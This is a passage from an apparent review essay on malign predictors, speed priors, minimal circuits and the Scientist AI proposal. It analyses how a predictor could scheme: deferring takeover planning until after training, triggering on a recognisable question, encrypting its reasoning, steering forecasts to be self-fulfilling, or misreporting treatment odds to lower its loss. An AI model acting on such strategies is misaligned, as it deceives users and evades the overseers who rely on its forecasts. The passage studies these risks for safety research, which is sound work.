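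A predictor can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the malign superintelligence it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person trying as hard as possible to write what such an AI would write. Taking that person's advice would be unwise, even though the person has only human abilities. The predictor can imitate such an AI even if its training data contain no text by one, as long as it can infer that one might exist.

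To use invented numbers, suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to people solving alignment within a year, and one in ten thousand to a malign superintelligence already existing in secret. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such an AI could arrange for almost any observation that a prompt describes. If the prompt says that the solution exists, the AI is then 100 times more likely than people to be its author. The AI is also the more likely source of anything else a prompt asks for that had less than a one in ten thousand chance of happening in the ordinary way.

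The paper discusses many remedies, and each has a weakness.

| Remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Describe a world where a disaster has stopped chip production, so that new powerful AIs are unlikely | A malign AI may already exist |
| Train only on text from before powerful AIs | The predictor loses recent knowledge |
| Specify that developers built their AIs by a safe method | Someone has to know which methods are safe |
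| Split the work into many small, separate requests | Each request may add another chance of a malign author |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some will get through, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful answers take this form |
| Ask only for what people could plausibly produce | The predictor's greater abilities go unused |

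Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful prompts could safely get work as good as the most capable group of people could do, but not better. They also point out that predicting the future is fairly safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but that the method fails if they are likely to exist, which is when people most need help.

AI-written text has become far more common since 2023, which raises the probability that an AI wrote any given text. Suppose texts of the quality someone requests are five times as common among AI-written texts as among human ones. If AIs write 2% of all texts on the subject, the chance that an AI wrote this one is about 9%. If they write half, it is about 83%. The probability also rises as AIs improve, because the factor of five grows. Hubinger and colleagues note that in 1990 an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly between people, whereas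 by 2022 a sufficiently strong one had to involve a machine.

The growth also weakens two of the remedies. Filtering out AI-written text becomes harder when there is more of it and much of it is unlabeled, and training only on older text means giving up more knowledge every year. But most AI-written text serves ordinary purposes, so inferring that an AI wrote something doesn't necessarily mean inferring that a schemer did. The argument depends on the most likely AI author being both misaligned and interested in the reader, and the amount of AI-written text is poor evidence about that. The experiments on emergent misalignment are more relevant because they suggest that models can infer a malicious author and then write as one, though they don't suggest that models can infer a strategy beyond their own abilities.

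As with language-model characters, the Scientist AI is exposed mainly when someone uses it to generate documents, and possibly also when the Explainer writes long arguments.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Real agents can also react to the system's answers. Researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that affect the outcome they are about. Suppose a newspaper asks the system how likely the migraine drug is to run out this winter and publishes the answer. If it publishes 5%, nobody stocks up and the chance of a shortage is 5%. If it publishes 80%, people stock up and the chance is 80%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, as with the bank run.

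Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating a released answer as an intervention. The Predictor estimates what would happen if someone set the published number to *q*, written do(release *q*), and a consistent answer is one that satisfies

*q* = P(shortage | do(release *q*))

The "do" matters because a high published forecast would normally be a clue that the forecaster had seen low stocks, but a number set by intervention provides no such clue. It can change what people do next, but not the Predictor's estimate of how much of the drug is already in the warehouses. Designers could teach the Predictor this distinction by including small artificial cases of self-fulfilling forecasts in its training data.

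In the shortage example, both 5% and 80% are consistent, so the code around the Predictor has to choose between them. A sensible criterion would favor 5% because it leads to less harm.

Sometimes any forecast will be wrong once people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is wrong because the hospital then provides the care, and a forecast of 20% is wrong because it doesn't. A predictor that chose its forecast to get the best expected score would forecast exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care. These patients would then go without the extra care, which leads to the most deaths.

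The Scientist AI's fallback could make the same mistake. When no answer is consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code can release the one closest to being consistent. A forecast of 70% misses the true figure by 20 percentage points, while any higher forecast misses by more than 50. The guardrail might not block the 70% forecast either, because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it. If the hospital gives no extra care when it has no forecast, the chance of death is 90% whether the forecast is released or withheld. The design allows the code to prefer answers that lead to less harm, but in this hospital that criterion would have to override closeness.

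Agents who know how the code chooses which forecast to publish could exploit it. Suppose the question is whether most doctors will prescribe the migraine drug next year, and either a high or a low forecast would be self-fulfilling. The manufacturer announces that if the forecast is low, it will stop making an unrelated drug that saves lives. The low forecast would now lead to more harm, so the code publishes the high one. The manufacturer has steered the published answer even though the Predictor was honest.

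#### Would a predictor want its forecasts to come true?

The more serious worry is a predictor that chooses forecasts for their effects. Hubinger and colleagues warn that one that tried to be as accurate as possible would favor stable, predictable outcomes, and that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Hudson lists four ways a system could come to choose forecasts like this without anyone intending it:

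- It searches for the forecast with the highest expected score.
- Something other than ordinary training selects among predictors, such as competition between companies.
- It learns from historical data that its forecasts couldn't affect, and generalizes badly to situations where they can.
- Its developers use a training method that doesn't work by gradual adjustment.

The Scientist AI's rules forbid its developers from selecting a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The rules can't stop customers from abandoning forecasters whose predictions fail, and this selection would favor forecasters whose predictions are self-fulfilling.

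Bengio and colleagues illustrate how far their symmetry condition helps, using a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could steer the number to a chosen value without being wrong. Under their assumptions, a Predictor that satisfies the condition has to treat upward and downward moves as mirror images. It therefore can't draw the number toward +10 from both sides, but it could still keep the number near zero. They don't analyze how many real situations have a symmetry that would give useful protection.

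One way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts is to ask what would happen under each possible decision. But this gives a predictor scored on accuracy an incentive to influence the decision. Suppose treatment A succeeds 50% of the time and treatment B 25%. If the predictor reports both rates accurately, the doctor picks A, and the predictor's average log loss is one bit. If it falsely reports 20% for A, the doctor picks B, whose results are easier to predict, and the average loss falls to 0.81 bits.

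Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each by how much it beats the others. An easier question then gives no predictor an advantage, so none gains by influencing the doctor. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this scoring, and that in every equilibrium the doctor can identify the better treatment. The main proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In small simulations, this kind of training also removed manipulative behavior that predictors had already learned. The method is most useful for systems that learn from the outcomes of real decisions, which the Scientist AI is designed not to do.

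Another proposal is to ask the predictor about a world where nobody reads its answer. People could commit to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator gives a particular result, then ask what would happen in that case. An unread forecast can't frighten anyone into stocking up. Hubinger and colleagues are still pessimistic, because other AI systems may predict what the answer would have been and act on that. The predictor may also assign some probability to someone having tampered with the random number generator. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers a single Predictor, and they leave interactions between several to future work.

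### Doubts about being simulated

In the most speculative version, a system reasons about where its own observations come from. A 2024 forum post, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, presents the argument as a story. People ask an honest, superintelligent predictor whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight their alien neighbors or if they give in to the aliens' demands. On the ordinary evidence, fighting would turn out better.

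But simulating a predictor at the moment of a major decision would take few resources, so there might be millions of simulations for each real occasion. The predictor concludes that it is probably in one of them. Simulators might plausibly run them to influence real predictors that reason the same way. The predictor estimates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, so it expects them to reward advice to surrender by showing a satisfied president. It therefore forecasts that surrender will satisfy the president. If the predictor is actually in the real world and the president acts on this forecast, real people lose their territory.

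Christiano's argument fits this pattern, except that simulations are weighted by description length rather than counted. Under the universal prior, one simulation in an easily described part of a simple universe can have as much weight as millions elsewhere.

Another review of Xu's post also argues that the flaw extends beyond the universal prior to any system that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own observations, and can work out what kinds of civilization simple universes tend to produce. The reviewer imagines a being whom wizards summon to save their world. Ordinary physics explains that world well, but it doesn't explain why the being sees through its own eyes rather than a milkmaid's. Simulators interested in whoever makes the most important decisions would explain it. The being needs only a general theory of such simulators and can reason about them without running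 their universe step by step. A system with limited computing power could therefore be vulnerable too, and the reviewer warns against relying on systems being too weak to follow the reasoning.

Hubinger and colleagues call this problem anthropic capture. They think it depends on what the system is predicting. If it predicts what a particular physical process of data collection will record, simulations are irrelevant because they would be different processes. If it treats the origin of its data as unknown, simulators are one possible source. Better prompts can't solve the problem, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. The Scientist AI is closer to the first, safer case because its records name their sources and dates, but its language could still express the hypothesis that the whole world is a simulation.

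#### Do the simulators cancel out?

Simulators might want many different things, so their influence could cancel out. Suppose the ordinary evidence gives a 90% chance that the next trial of the migraine drug will find a benefit, and the system gives 20% weight to the hypothesis that simulators decide the result.

| What the simulators want | System's answer |
|---|---|
| To let events take their normal course | 90% |
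| A benefit or no benefit, with equal chances | 82% |
| No benefit | 72% |

In the middle row, the answer is less accurate than it should be, even though nobody has steered it toward a goal. The argument for steering works only if simulators intervene and the system can tell which way most of them lean. The 2024 post suggests that they might all want us to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and then does it.

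#### Refusing to be moved

The post's own reply is that decisions should depend on how much is at stake as well as on probabilities. Suppose there are 999 simulations for every real decision, but the real one affects a million times as much. The real decision then matters about a thousand times as much as all the simulations together, so someone who cares about consequences should act as though the world were real. The post's author thinks they are probably in a short simulation while writing about simulations. They still wouldn't take a $100 bet on seeing a thank-you message in the sky, because the winnings would be worthless if the simulation was about to end.

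This reply works for people making decisions, but the Scientist AI returns probabilities, and the problem in the story came from asking for a bare probability. Users could do some of the weighting themselves by asking how likely a result is, assuming the world is not a simulation. That would exclude the simulators, provided the system understood the assumption as intended.

Another reply treats the simulators as blackmailers. They have a reason to run simulations only if predictors give in, so a reasoner committed to never giving in removes that reason. Critics answer that a reasoner relies on its own beliefs to judge its situation. If a hypothesis about simulators already has most of the weight, their rewards and punishments look like ordinary facts about what will happen next, and the reasoner has no independent way to recognize them as blackmail.

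Another difficulty, which Hubinger and colleagues raise, is that refusing blackmail seems to require something more like an agent than a pure predictor. This is a particular problem for the Scientist AI, because a Predictor that changed its probabilities to discourage simulators would be choosing answers for their effects, which its design forbids. People or audited code could adopt the policy of refusing blackmail instead, but they would need to know how much of each probability came from the simulation hypothesis.

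Nobody has direct evidence of simulators who intervene. Major decisions that turn out normally are slight evidence against simulators who intervene often, but not against those waiting for one particular decision. According to the 2024 post, the argument probably won't matter in practice, at least for some time, because predictors are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

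People who know the argument don't usually let it change their lives, which suggests that a sensible AI might not either. The reviewer answers that people lack a detailed theory of which civilizations exist and what they simulate. If such a theory explained a constant of physics that nothing else could explain, it would be reasonable to believe it. This version of the worry depends mainly on whether anyone, human or AI, could ever develop a theory that precise.

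## Penalizing computation: speed priors and minimal circuits

Running a universe until it produces civilizations takes an enormous amount of computation, and working out how to deceive a regulator takes some too. Researchers have therefore proposed penalizing hypotheses, or the circuits that make predictions, for the computation they use. The universal prior has no such penalty. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out, a program that repeats an operation more times can even be simpler than one that repeats it fewer times, because some huge numbers are shorter to write than smaller ones. "Repeat 10¹⁰⁰ times" takes only a few characters, while a typical fifty-digit number has to be written out in full, which takes about 166 bits.

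### Levin's measure and the speed prior

The computer scientist Leonid Levin measured the complexity of a string *x* by adding a program's length to the logarithm of its running time, and taking the program for which the sum is smallest:

Kt(*x*) = min [ℓ(*p*) + log₂ *t*(*p*, *x*)], over every program *p* that prints *x*

Here *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps the program takes to print *x*. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, so running for 2⁴⁰⁰ steps (about 10¹²⁰) adds 400 bits on top of the program's length. That is far more steps than any computer anyone could build could run, yet the program would get the same penalty for only fifty extra characters of text.

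Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turned this measure into a prior by dividing each program's usual weight by its running time:

S(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) / *t*(*p*, *x*)

In the earlier example of a string that begins 0101, a ten-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a thirteen-bit program prints 0101 followed by 1s. Under the universal prior, the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. If the shorter program needs 128 steps to print five bits and the longer one needs 8, their penalized lengths are 17 and 16 bits, and the probability of a 0 falls to 1/3.

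Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the original speed prior in 2002, defining it through a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase *i*, a program of length ℓ gets 2^(*i*−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit of length halves its time. In phase 10, for example, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and an eight-bit program gets 4. A program finishes in the phase whose number equals its Levin cost, rounded up, and later phases have less weight. The prior also weights programs by length within each phase. Filan and colleagues showed that a program's weight is then 2^(−2ℓ)/*t*, up to a constant factor, where *t* is its running time, so length counts twice and running time once.

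### What speed priors can learn

Filan and colleagues proved that penalizing slow programs doesn't ruin the predictions, provided that the data come from a source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the data exactly and takes *n*² steps to print the first *n* bits. Its weight is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰/*n*², so by the standard bound for mixtures of hypotheses, the total log loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ *n* bits. After a million bits of data, this bound is about 140 bits, compared with 100 under the universal prior. A predictor that always guesses the likelier bit incurs at least one bit of log loss per mistake, so it makes at most 140 mistakes in a million guesses. For random sources, the expected number of mistakes beyond those made by someone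 who knows the true probabilities grows no faster than about √(*n* log *n*), so the average excess per guess shrinks toward zero.

The guarantee is useless for slow sources. If the program took 2ⁿ steps to print *n* bits, the limit would be 100 + *n* bits, which is worse than guessing each bit by coin toss. For Schmidhuber's prior, Filan and colleagues could prove a good limit only for data without randomness, and they suspect it fails for random sources.

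They also studied how long it takes to calculate the priors. Nobody can calculate the universal prior, so any finite time is an improvement, but the calculations are still far too slow for practical use. With their method, the time grows exponentially with the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponentially for their own. Ignoring constants, ten bits of data would take about a million steps for the first and 2¹⁰²⁴ for the second. If a fast program generated the data, the times fall to polynomial and exponential, respectively.

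No method can calculate either prior in polynomial time in general. If one could, a program could run the predictor, find the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, and print the other. That program would also run in polynomial time, so by the theorem the predictor would learn to predict it after few mistakes. But the predictor would be wrong every time, which is a contradiction. A predictor with this kind of guarantee must therefore use more computation than the sources it can learn. The guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who can run a copy of the predictor, however the designers set the penalty.

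### Is the penalty large enough?

Filan and colleagues proved that all data that no program can print within *t* steps have a combined prior probability of at most 1/*t*. Data that take more than 2⁴⁰⁰ steps therefore have a combined probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. This bound seems to eliminate civilizations in simulated universes, but it also applies to the true explanation if our own universe takes that long to compute.

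In the earlier count for the migraine drug records, the honest program took 700 bits and the malign one 670. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that computing our universe's history takes 2⁴⁰⁰ steps. The malign program has to run another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours on their computers, and each step of their simulation takes many steps of their physics. The table compares a slowdown of 2²⁰, or about a million, with one of 2⁶⁰.

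| | Honest program | Malign program, slowdown of 2²⁰ | Malign program, slowdown of 2⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 700 bits | 670 bits | 670 bits |
| Logarithm of running time | 400 bits | 420 bits | 460 bits |
| Levin's cost | 1,100 bits | 1,090 bits | 1,130 bits |
| Schmidhuber's version, with length counted twice | 1,800 bits | 1,760 bits | 1,800 bits |

The two programs are equal at a slowdown of 2³⁰, or about a billion, under Levin's measure and 2⁶⁰ under Schmidhuber's. The 400 bits for our universe appear in every column and cancel out, so the comparison depends on how much the agents slow the calculation. Dennett's chess computer in the Game of Life gives a very rough estimate of that slowdown. Finding one move means updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, or about 2⁶⁰ updates. If an ordinary chess program takes a billion operations, the slowdown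 is about 2³⁰, the break-even point for Levin's measure.

But the agents may not need a full simulation. If they find a way to predict our records that takes only 2³⁰⁰ steps in total, their program scores 970 bits by Levin's measure, 130 fewer than the honest one, and penalizing running time helps them. An honest program could use the same shortcut, but it would need extra bits to specify it, whereas the agents in the malign program discover it themselves.

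A logarithmic penalty is also small compared with the amount of data. A penalty of 400 bits is one part in 20,000 of the million bytes in Xu's estimate for an important decision. A slow hypothesis can easily make up for that penalty by compressing the observations slightly better.

### When the penalty is too large

A steeper penalty would rule out simulated universes. At one bit per thousand steps, the penalty for 2⁴⁰⁰ steps would be about 10¹¹⁷ bits. But it would also apply to ordinary reasoning.

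In the earlier example of a woman's forty walks to the shop, recording the walks step by step took 960 bits, and describing them by her goal took 290. Suppose working out the forty routes from a map takes 2²⁰ steps of computation, while reading them from a list takes about a thousand. Levin's measure adds 20 bits to the goal-based account and about 10 to the list, for totals of 310 and about 970, so the goal-based account is still far shorter. With a penalty of one bit per thousand steps, the totals are about 1,340 for the goal-based account and 961 for the list. The list now has the lower total, but it can't be used to predict what she will do when the council closes Mill Street.

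A penalty this steep therefore favors memorized answers over explanations. A designer needs a penalty steep enough to exclude schemers without also excluding the reasoning the system needs, and such a penalty may not exist.

### Minimal circuits

A program can repeat an operation a trillion times with a short loop. A Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of gates that each combine a few bits, needs separate gates for every repetition. Looking for the circuit with the fewest gates therefore penalizes computation much more steeply than Levin's measure.

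In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could be a "daemon", his word for a goal-seeking process that performs well only while doing so serves its goals. A daemon in a trained network would be an inner optimizer. His example task was predicting his own behavior to a given accuracy. He was fairly sure that daemons are a problem for the universal prior, which doesn't penalize computation, but he suspected that they aren't when computation is the only thing penalized.

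His informal argument is that scheming takes extra gates. If a circuit predicts well only because that serves some further goal, part of it has to compute whether to predict well. Replacing that part with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that predicts equally well and has no way to switch to predicting badly. If prediction takes a million gates and computing whether to predict well takes five thousand, the circuit with 1,005,000 gates can't be the smallest.

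This argument is difficult to turn into a proof. Nobody had a precise definition of a goal-seeking part, and the gates of such a part could be mixed up with the rest of the circuit. In the extreme case, a cryptographic method could scramble the two together so that no efficient procedure could separate them. A commenter correctly replied that the argument only requires a smaller circuit to exist, whether or not anyone can find it efficiently. But the obvious way to prove that such a circuit exists is to show how to build it, and scrambling blocks most proofs of that type.

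#### Tasks that contain agents

The claim also needs an exception, because if the task is to reproduce every step of a computer that simulates a person, the smallest circuit will simulate that person too. Christiano expected any theorem to exclude tasks with goal-seeking built into them. But a system that explains human text has to predict people, so the exception could cover much of what a Scientist AI does.

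Another commenter showed how saving gates could give a modeled person more influence. The task is to predict what Christiano will say after thinking for *n* steps, for any *n* up to some maximum. The straightforward circuit chains many copies of a one-step simulation and adds a selector that picks the *n*th result. But if the simulated Christiano is willing to hold his answer unchanged after his *n* steps, a smaller circuit can omit the selector and always take the last result, though it works only as long as he cooperates.

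Limited computation can also produce unwanted goals directly. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but working out every decision from that aim would have taken too much thought. So people simply want tasty food and friends, even where this no longer leads to more descendants. A small circuit might likewise contain ready-made goals that fit only its training tasks. Christiano agreed this was important and said his argument plausibly covered only processes that solve the task as a means to some other end.

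### Hubinger's construction

Evan Hubinger, who later led the work on conditioning predictive models, gave a conditional answer to Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He accepted that a deceptive model needs extra computation to keep checking whether training is over, but objected that a penalty on the whole circuit may not apply to what the circuit finds when it runs.

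Some tasks come with their own training data, such as "classify this image according to these examples". A circuit that has to handle a vast number of such tasks can't store a solution to each one. It may need a general learning method, which finds a solution to the task it has been given and then runs it. The construction has four steps:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a required average score works by learning. It searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and then follows it.
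2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task, which begins by picking one of the originals at random and then stays within it, with the same rewards.
4. The expected score on the large task is the average score over the originals, so the smallest circuit for the set is also the smallest for the large task. When the bad task comes up, that circuit finds the deceptive policy and follows it.

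The circuit contains no unnecessary deliberation. Its learning method uses as few gates as possible, but the fastest way to search doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. If the search favors policies with short descriptions, for example, the original worry about simplicity applies again, because a powerful planner with a simple goal can have a very short description, and most simple goals differ from those of its users.

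#### What the construction settles

The proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". As a commenter pointed out, it would work equally well for any other property of a policy. The conclusion therefore depends on the two assumptions, which Hubinger argued for informally but did not prove.

Critics mainly attacked the first one. A penalty that removes unnecessary deliberation should also remove unnecessary searching, so the smallest circuit might contain good rules of thumb or a table of answers instead. Hubinger replied that a table grows with every problem, while a learning method needs about the same amount of computation for each problem, so learning takes less computation than a table once there are enough problems. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. Following the slope downhill works for all such curves, and no table could list them all.

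This reply makes the first assumption plausible for large and varied sets of tasks. The second assumption is less secure, because nobody in the discussion produced a task on which the learning method that needs the least computation finds a deceptive policy. The construction therefore shows that Christiano's informal argument can't give a general guarantee without ruling out this case, but not that small circuits are usually deceptive. Hubinger also wrote that the result doesn't carry over directly to real machine learning systems, and that penalizing computation might still be part of a solution.

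#### Later work

Christiano found the construction reasonably convincing, but he didn't think it was a reason not to penalize computation. If a penalized search is safe and works as well as any other, the same precaution could apply to searches inside the model. Suppose a model learns a smaller model and uses it to make a forecast that nobody can check for decades. People who understand the danger would trust the forecast more if the inner search had also penalized computation, so training on their judgments would encourage the model to search that way. He was unsure whether this could work at every level.

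Several researchers tried in 2022 to make the penalty carry over to inner searches, but found a problem with each obvious way of measuring computation. Penalizing the average amount pushes the inner search toward tables of memorized answers, while penalizing the worst case leaves everything except the slowest calculation almost unconstrained. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews these attempts and adds new proposals. It limits the original conjecture to sets of tasks that don't require deception. It also speculates that a penalty applied while a model runs could rule out deceptive models that encrypt their reasoning to hide it.

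*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, also from 2022, argues that penalizing a program's length and running time together probably works against deception, and its author doesn't fully accept Hubinger's proof. The post also separates four quantities that people often confuse: a program's length, its running time, the number of gates in an equivalent circuit, and that circuit's depth. An argument about one of these need not hold for the others. Hubinger once hoped that a prior based on circuits might rule out deceptive models, but he later gave up this hope and said he expected more from experiments than from theory.

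### Can the Scientist AI afford to scheme?

Bengio and colleagues used a related argument in the 2025 version of their proposal. They argued that the neural network that evaluates theories always has less computing power than it could use, whether in size, training or time per question, so any additional work, such as devising a long-term plan for a takeover, would make its predictions less precise somewhere else. *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) applies similar reasoning to machine learning in general. It proposes that training should favor programs that use less computation, because deceptive programs have to use some of theirs to plan the deception.

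If scheming does take computation away from prediction, even a tiny loss could matter. Suppose that doubling the network's computation improves its predictions by 0.01 bits per record, and that a scheme uses 0.1% of the computation. The loss is then about 0.000014 bits per record, or 144 bits over ten million records, which would be enough to decide a comparison between two complete hypotheses. But training doesn't compare complete hypotheses. It adjusts the network's weights in small steps, using noisy samples of the data, and a difference of 0.000014 bits per record might never affect the training.

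#### When the cost arises

Training penalizes a scheming network for worse predictions only on the questions it scores. The network doesn't need to plan a takeover while predicting tomorrow's rain. It could do all the planning after training, on the one question that matters for the takeover, when a worse prediction no longer affects its weights.

During training, it would only have to check whether that question had arrived. This check might take very little computation, because the network already has to read the date and subject of every question to answer it. The scheme would take more if it required constant work, such as keeping false answers consistent with one another or avoiding detection by several different tests.

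Saving computation may also bring no benefit. An ordinary network of fixed size performs the same operations whatever the question, so the parts that predict human plans still run when the question is about rain. Using those parts for a scheme then would not necessarily take anything away from the prediction. The argument from scarce computation works only where the scheme and the prediction compete for the same resources.

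#### Planning ability the network already has

To predict what the manufacturer's representative will say on Thursday, the network needs some way to work out how people pursue goals. This ability may take a million gates, but it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for them. Applying it to another goal might take a few hundred more. Christiano's argument rules out deliberation that contributes nothing to the task, but most of the deliberation here contributes a great deal. The penalty can therefore discourage only the few hundred extra gates, and it is weak because there are so few of them.

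The same reuse of a planning rule meant that malign versions of the honest account took few bits to specify. Coarse models of people reduce the danger, since a network that models the representative as only a few habits has no general planner to reuse. But a better planner helps the network answer questions about new situations and capable agents.

A schemer's answer can even be easier to compute than the true one. Working out whether the migraine drug damages livers takes a lot of biochemistry, while working out what the manufacturer would like people to believe takes almost none. A malign hypothesis in which the manufacturer chooses only the answer to the decisive question therefore saves computation there, and a penalty on running time would count in its favor. The saving doesn't make it the most probable hypothesis, because it still has to use the biochemistry on the questions that people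 check, and its extra length still counts against it.

Limited computation therefore protects best against remote threats, such as civilizations in simulated universes, and much less well against a manufacturer whose wishes are simple to state and whom the network has to model anyway.

#### Should the prior include a penalty?

Unlike the protection from scarcity, a penalty in the prior would not fade as computing power grows, but a logarithmic penalty is much smaller. In the earlier example, the theory of the walker's neurons lost 900 bits because the exact calculation could not be done, which turned its 116-bit lead over the goal-based account into a large deficit. If the exact calculation took 2⁸⁰ steps, compared with 2²⁰ for the goal-based account, Levin's measure would penalize the theory by only 60 bits more, leaving it 56 bits ahead before counting its greater length.

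An explicit penalty would also change the posterior that the Predictor is supposed to approach. A speed prior would give a true but slow theory less weight, however much computing power the Predictor had. That may be acceptable for theories about other universes, but it is harder to accept for a slow, accurate model of how a drug harms the liver, especially if the faster models underestimate the harm.

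#### Do trained networks prefer short or fast solutions?

The theorems about speed priors compare programs of different lengths and running times, and Christiano's question compares circuits of different sizes. Critics of these arguments point out that ordinary training instead adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are already fixed. One suggestion is that training favors solutions with small weights, but it's unclear how this relates to short descriptions or fast calculation. So we can't tell from results about ideal priors whether training a Predictor would favor or discourage scheming.

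Running time does vary when a system reasons in several steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues proposed that the Scientist AI could generate explanations while it works on a question, and be trained to favor short explanations that reduce its uncertainty. This gives designers a natural place to penalize computation, but a penalty on written explanations might just move the reasoning into the network itself, where people can't read it.

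An experiment could directly measure how much accuracy a predictor loses by scheming. Researchers could train pairs of predictors on the same records and teach one of each pair to understate a particular risk whenever a certain cue appears. They could then compare the two predictors' accuracy on everything else, varying the size of the networks and how hard the cue is to recognize. If the deceptive predictors were measurably less accurate only when the networks were small or the cue was hard to recognize, limited computation would do little to prevent scheming in a large system whose most important questions are easy to recognize.

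## Restricting which hypotheses can be stated

A penalty makes a malign hypothesis less probable, but a large enough advantage elsewhere can offset it. A stricter approach is to exclude such hypotheses from the class, the set of all hypotheses the system can consider. An excluded hypothesis has a prior of zero, so it never gains weight, however well it fits the data. If no hypothesis in the class can describe an agent that chooses the predictions, none can let such an agent influence an answer.

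The same is true of correct hypotheses. Suppose the class contains only two accounts of the forum posts about the migraine drug. In both, patients write independently, and 80% of posts are favorable if the drug works and 20% if it doesn't. In fact the drug is useless, and the manufacturer has paid for so many posts that 95% are favorable. If the odds start even, then after twenty posts, nineteen of them favorable, the system will give odds of 69 billion to one that the drug works. More posts will only make it more confident. The limit on total error doesn't help, because it compares the system only with hypotheses in its class. Here even the better of the two accounts loses an average of about 0.14 bits more per post than the true one, so the gap in total loss keeps growing as posts are added.

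### Sparse causal models in plain language

In the 2025 version of the Scientist AI, a theory is a causal graph. Each point in the graph is a statement in plain language or a formal notation, arrows lead to it from its direct causes, and a rule called a mechanism gives its probability once those causes are known. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to favor sparse graphs, which have many simple mechanisms with few causes each. A graph for the drug question might look like this:

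| Statement | Direct causes | Probabilities to specify |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works | none | 1 |
| The manufacturer wants to sell more of the drug | none | 1 |
| Patients felt relief | The drug works | 2 |
| The manufacturer paid for posts | The manufacturer wants to sell more of the drug | 2 |
| The posts praise the drug | Patients felt relief; the manufacturer paid for posts | 4 |
| An independent trial finds a benefit | The drug works | 2 |

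The graph needs 12 numbers, while a table covering every combination of the six statements would need 63. The manufacturer's motive has its own line and affects the posts only through the payment. No arrow leads from the motive to the trial, so given whether the drug works, the motive adds no information about the trial's result.

A malign version of this graph would need an extra arrow from the manufacturer's wish to the result of the trial, and a person reading the graph could notice it. But an innocent hypothesis might need that arrow too, because the manufacturer could have bribed the laboratory. Banning the arrow from the hypothesis class would prevent the system from representing a bribe. The reader would therefore have to ask what connects the wish to the result. A bribe could leave records, whereas in our world a wish doesn't decide results by itself.

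Reading the graph is enough only if the mechanisms are readable too. Bengio and colleagues don't limit the length of theories, because they want the class to be expressive. A mechanism can be a complicated formula or, as a last resort, the parameters of a trained machine learning model. They expect the prior to discourage using trained models because they take so many bits to describe, but this penalty matters less as data accumulate. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each adds 16 million bits to a theory. If it predicts medical scans better than any readable formula by two bits per scan, it makes up for its length after eight million scans.

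The number of inputs matters as well as the length of the code. A mechanism with three yes-or-no causes has only eight possible inputs, so it amounts to a list of eight probabilities, however long its code is. It can't distinguish the regulator's question from others unless one of those causes reveals it. A mechanism that receives the date and the full text of the question could recognize when to give a false answer. Limiting the inputs therefore limits what a hidden agent could know, even when nobody can read the code. Inputs are harder to limit for a medical scan, which has millions of pixels and may reveal the scanner's age.

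### The 2026 class of causal programs

The formal version makes the class of hypotheses as broad as possible. It describes the world by an infinite list of true-or-false statements. A causal model gives each statement a mechanism, which consists of a finite set of direct causes, a finite set of random bits, and a function that determines from these whether the statement is true. Nobody could write out infinitely many mechanisms, so the model is a program that takes a statement and returns its mechanism. The program can be of any length, and the prior must give every program in the class a positive weight. Bengio and colleagues need this breadth because their accuracy argument assumes that the class contains at least one correct model. They support this assumption by noting that a program could express every known scientific model.

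Two rules narrow the class of hypotheses. Causes can't come later than their effects, and an answer released by a system trained on a dataset can't be a direct or indirect cause of the records in that dataset.

| Hypothesis | In the class? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system's answer about the drug prompted the posts in its own training data | No | A released answer can't cause the data behind it |
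| Next year's approval of the drug caused last year's posts | No | A cause can't come later than its effect |
| Answers from an earlier version prompted some of the posts | Yes | Those answers came from a smaller dataset without these posts |
| The manufacturer paid for posts because it expected AI systems to read them | Yes | The expectation came before the posts |
| An agent decides which drugs do harm, and has so far done so exactly as honest biochemistry would predict | Yes | The agent's aims came before everything it decides |

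The rules prevent loops in which an answer helps create its own evidence. But they don't exclude agents who care about what an answer will cause, because an agent can act on an expected effect long before the answer exists.

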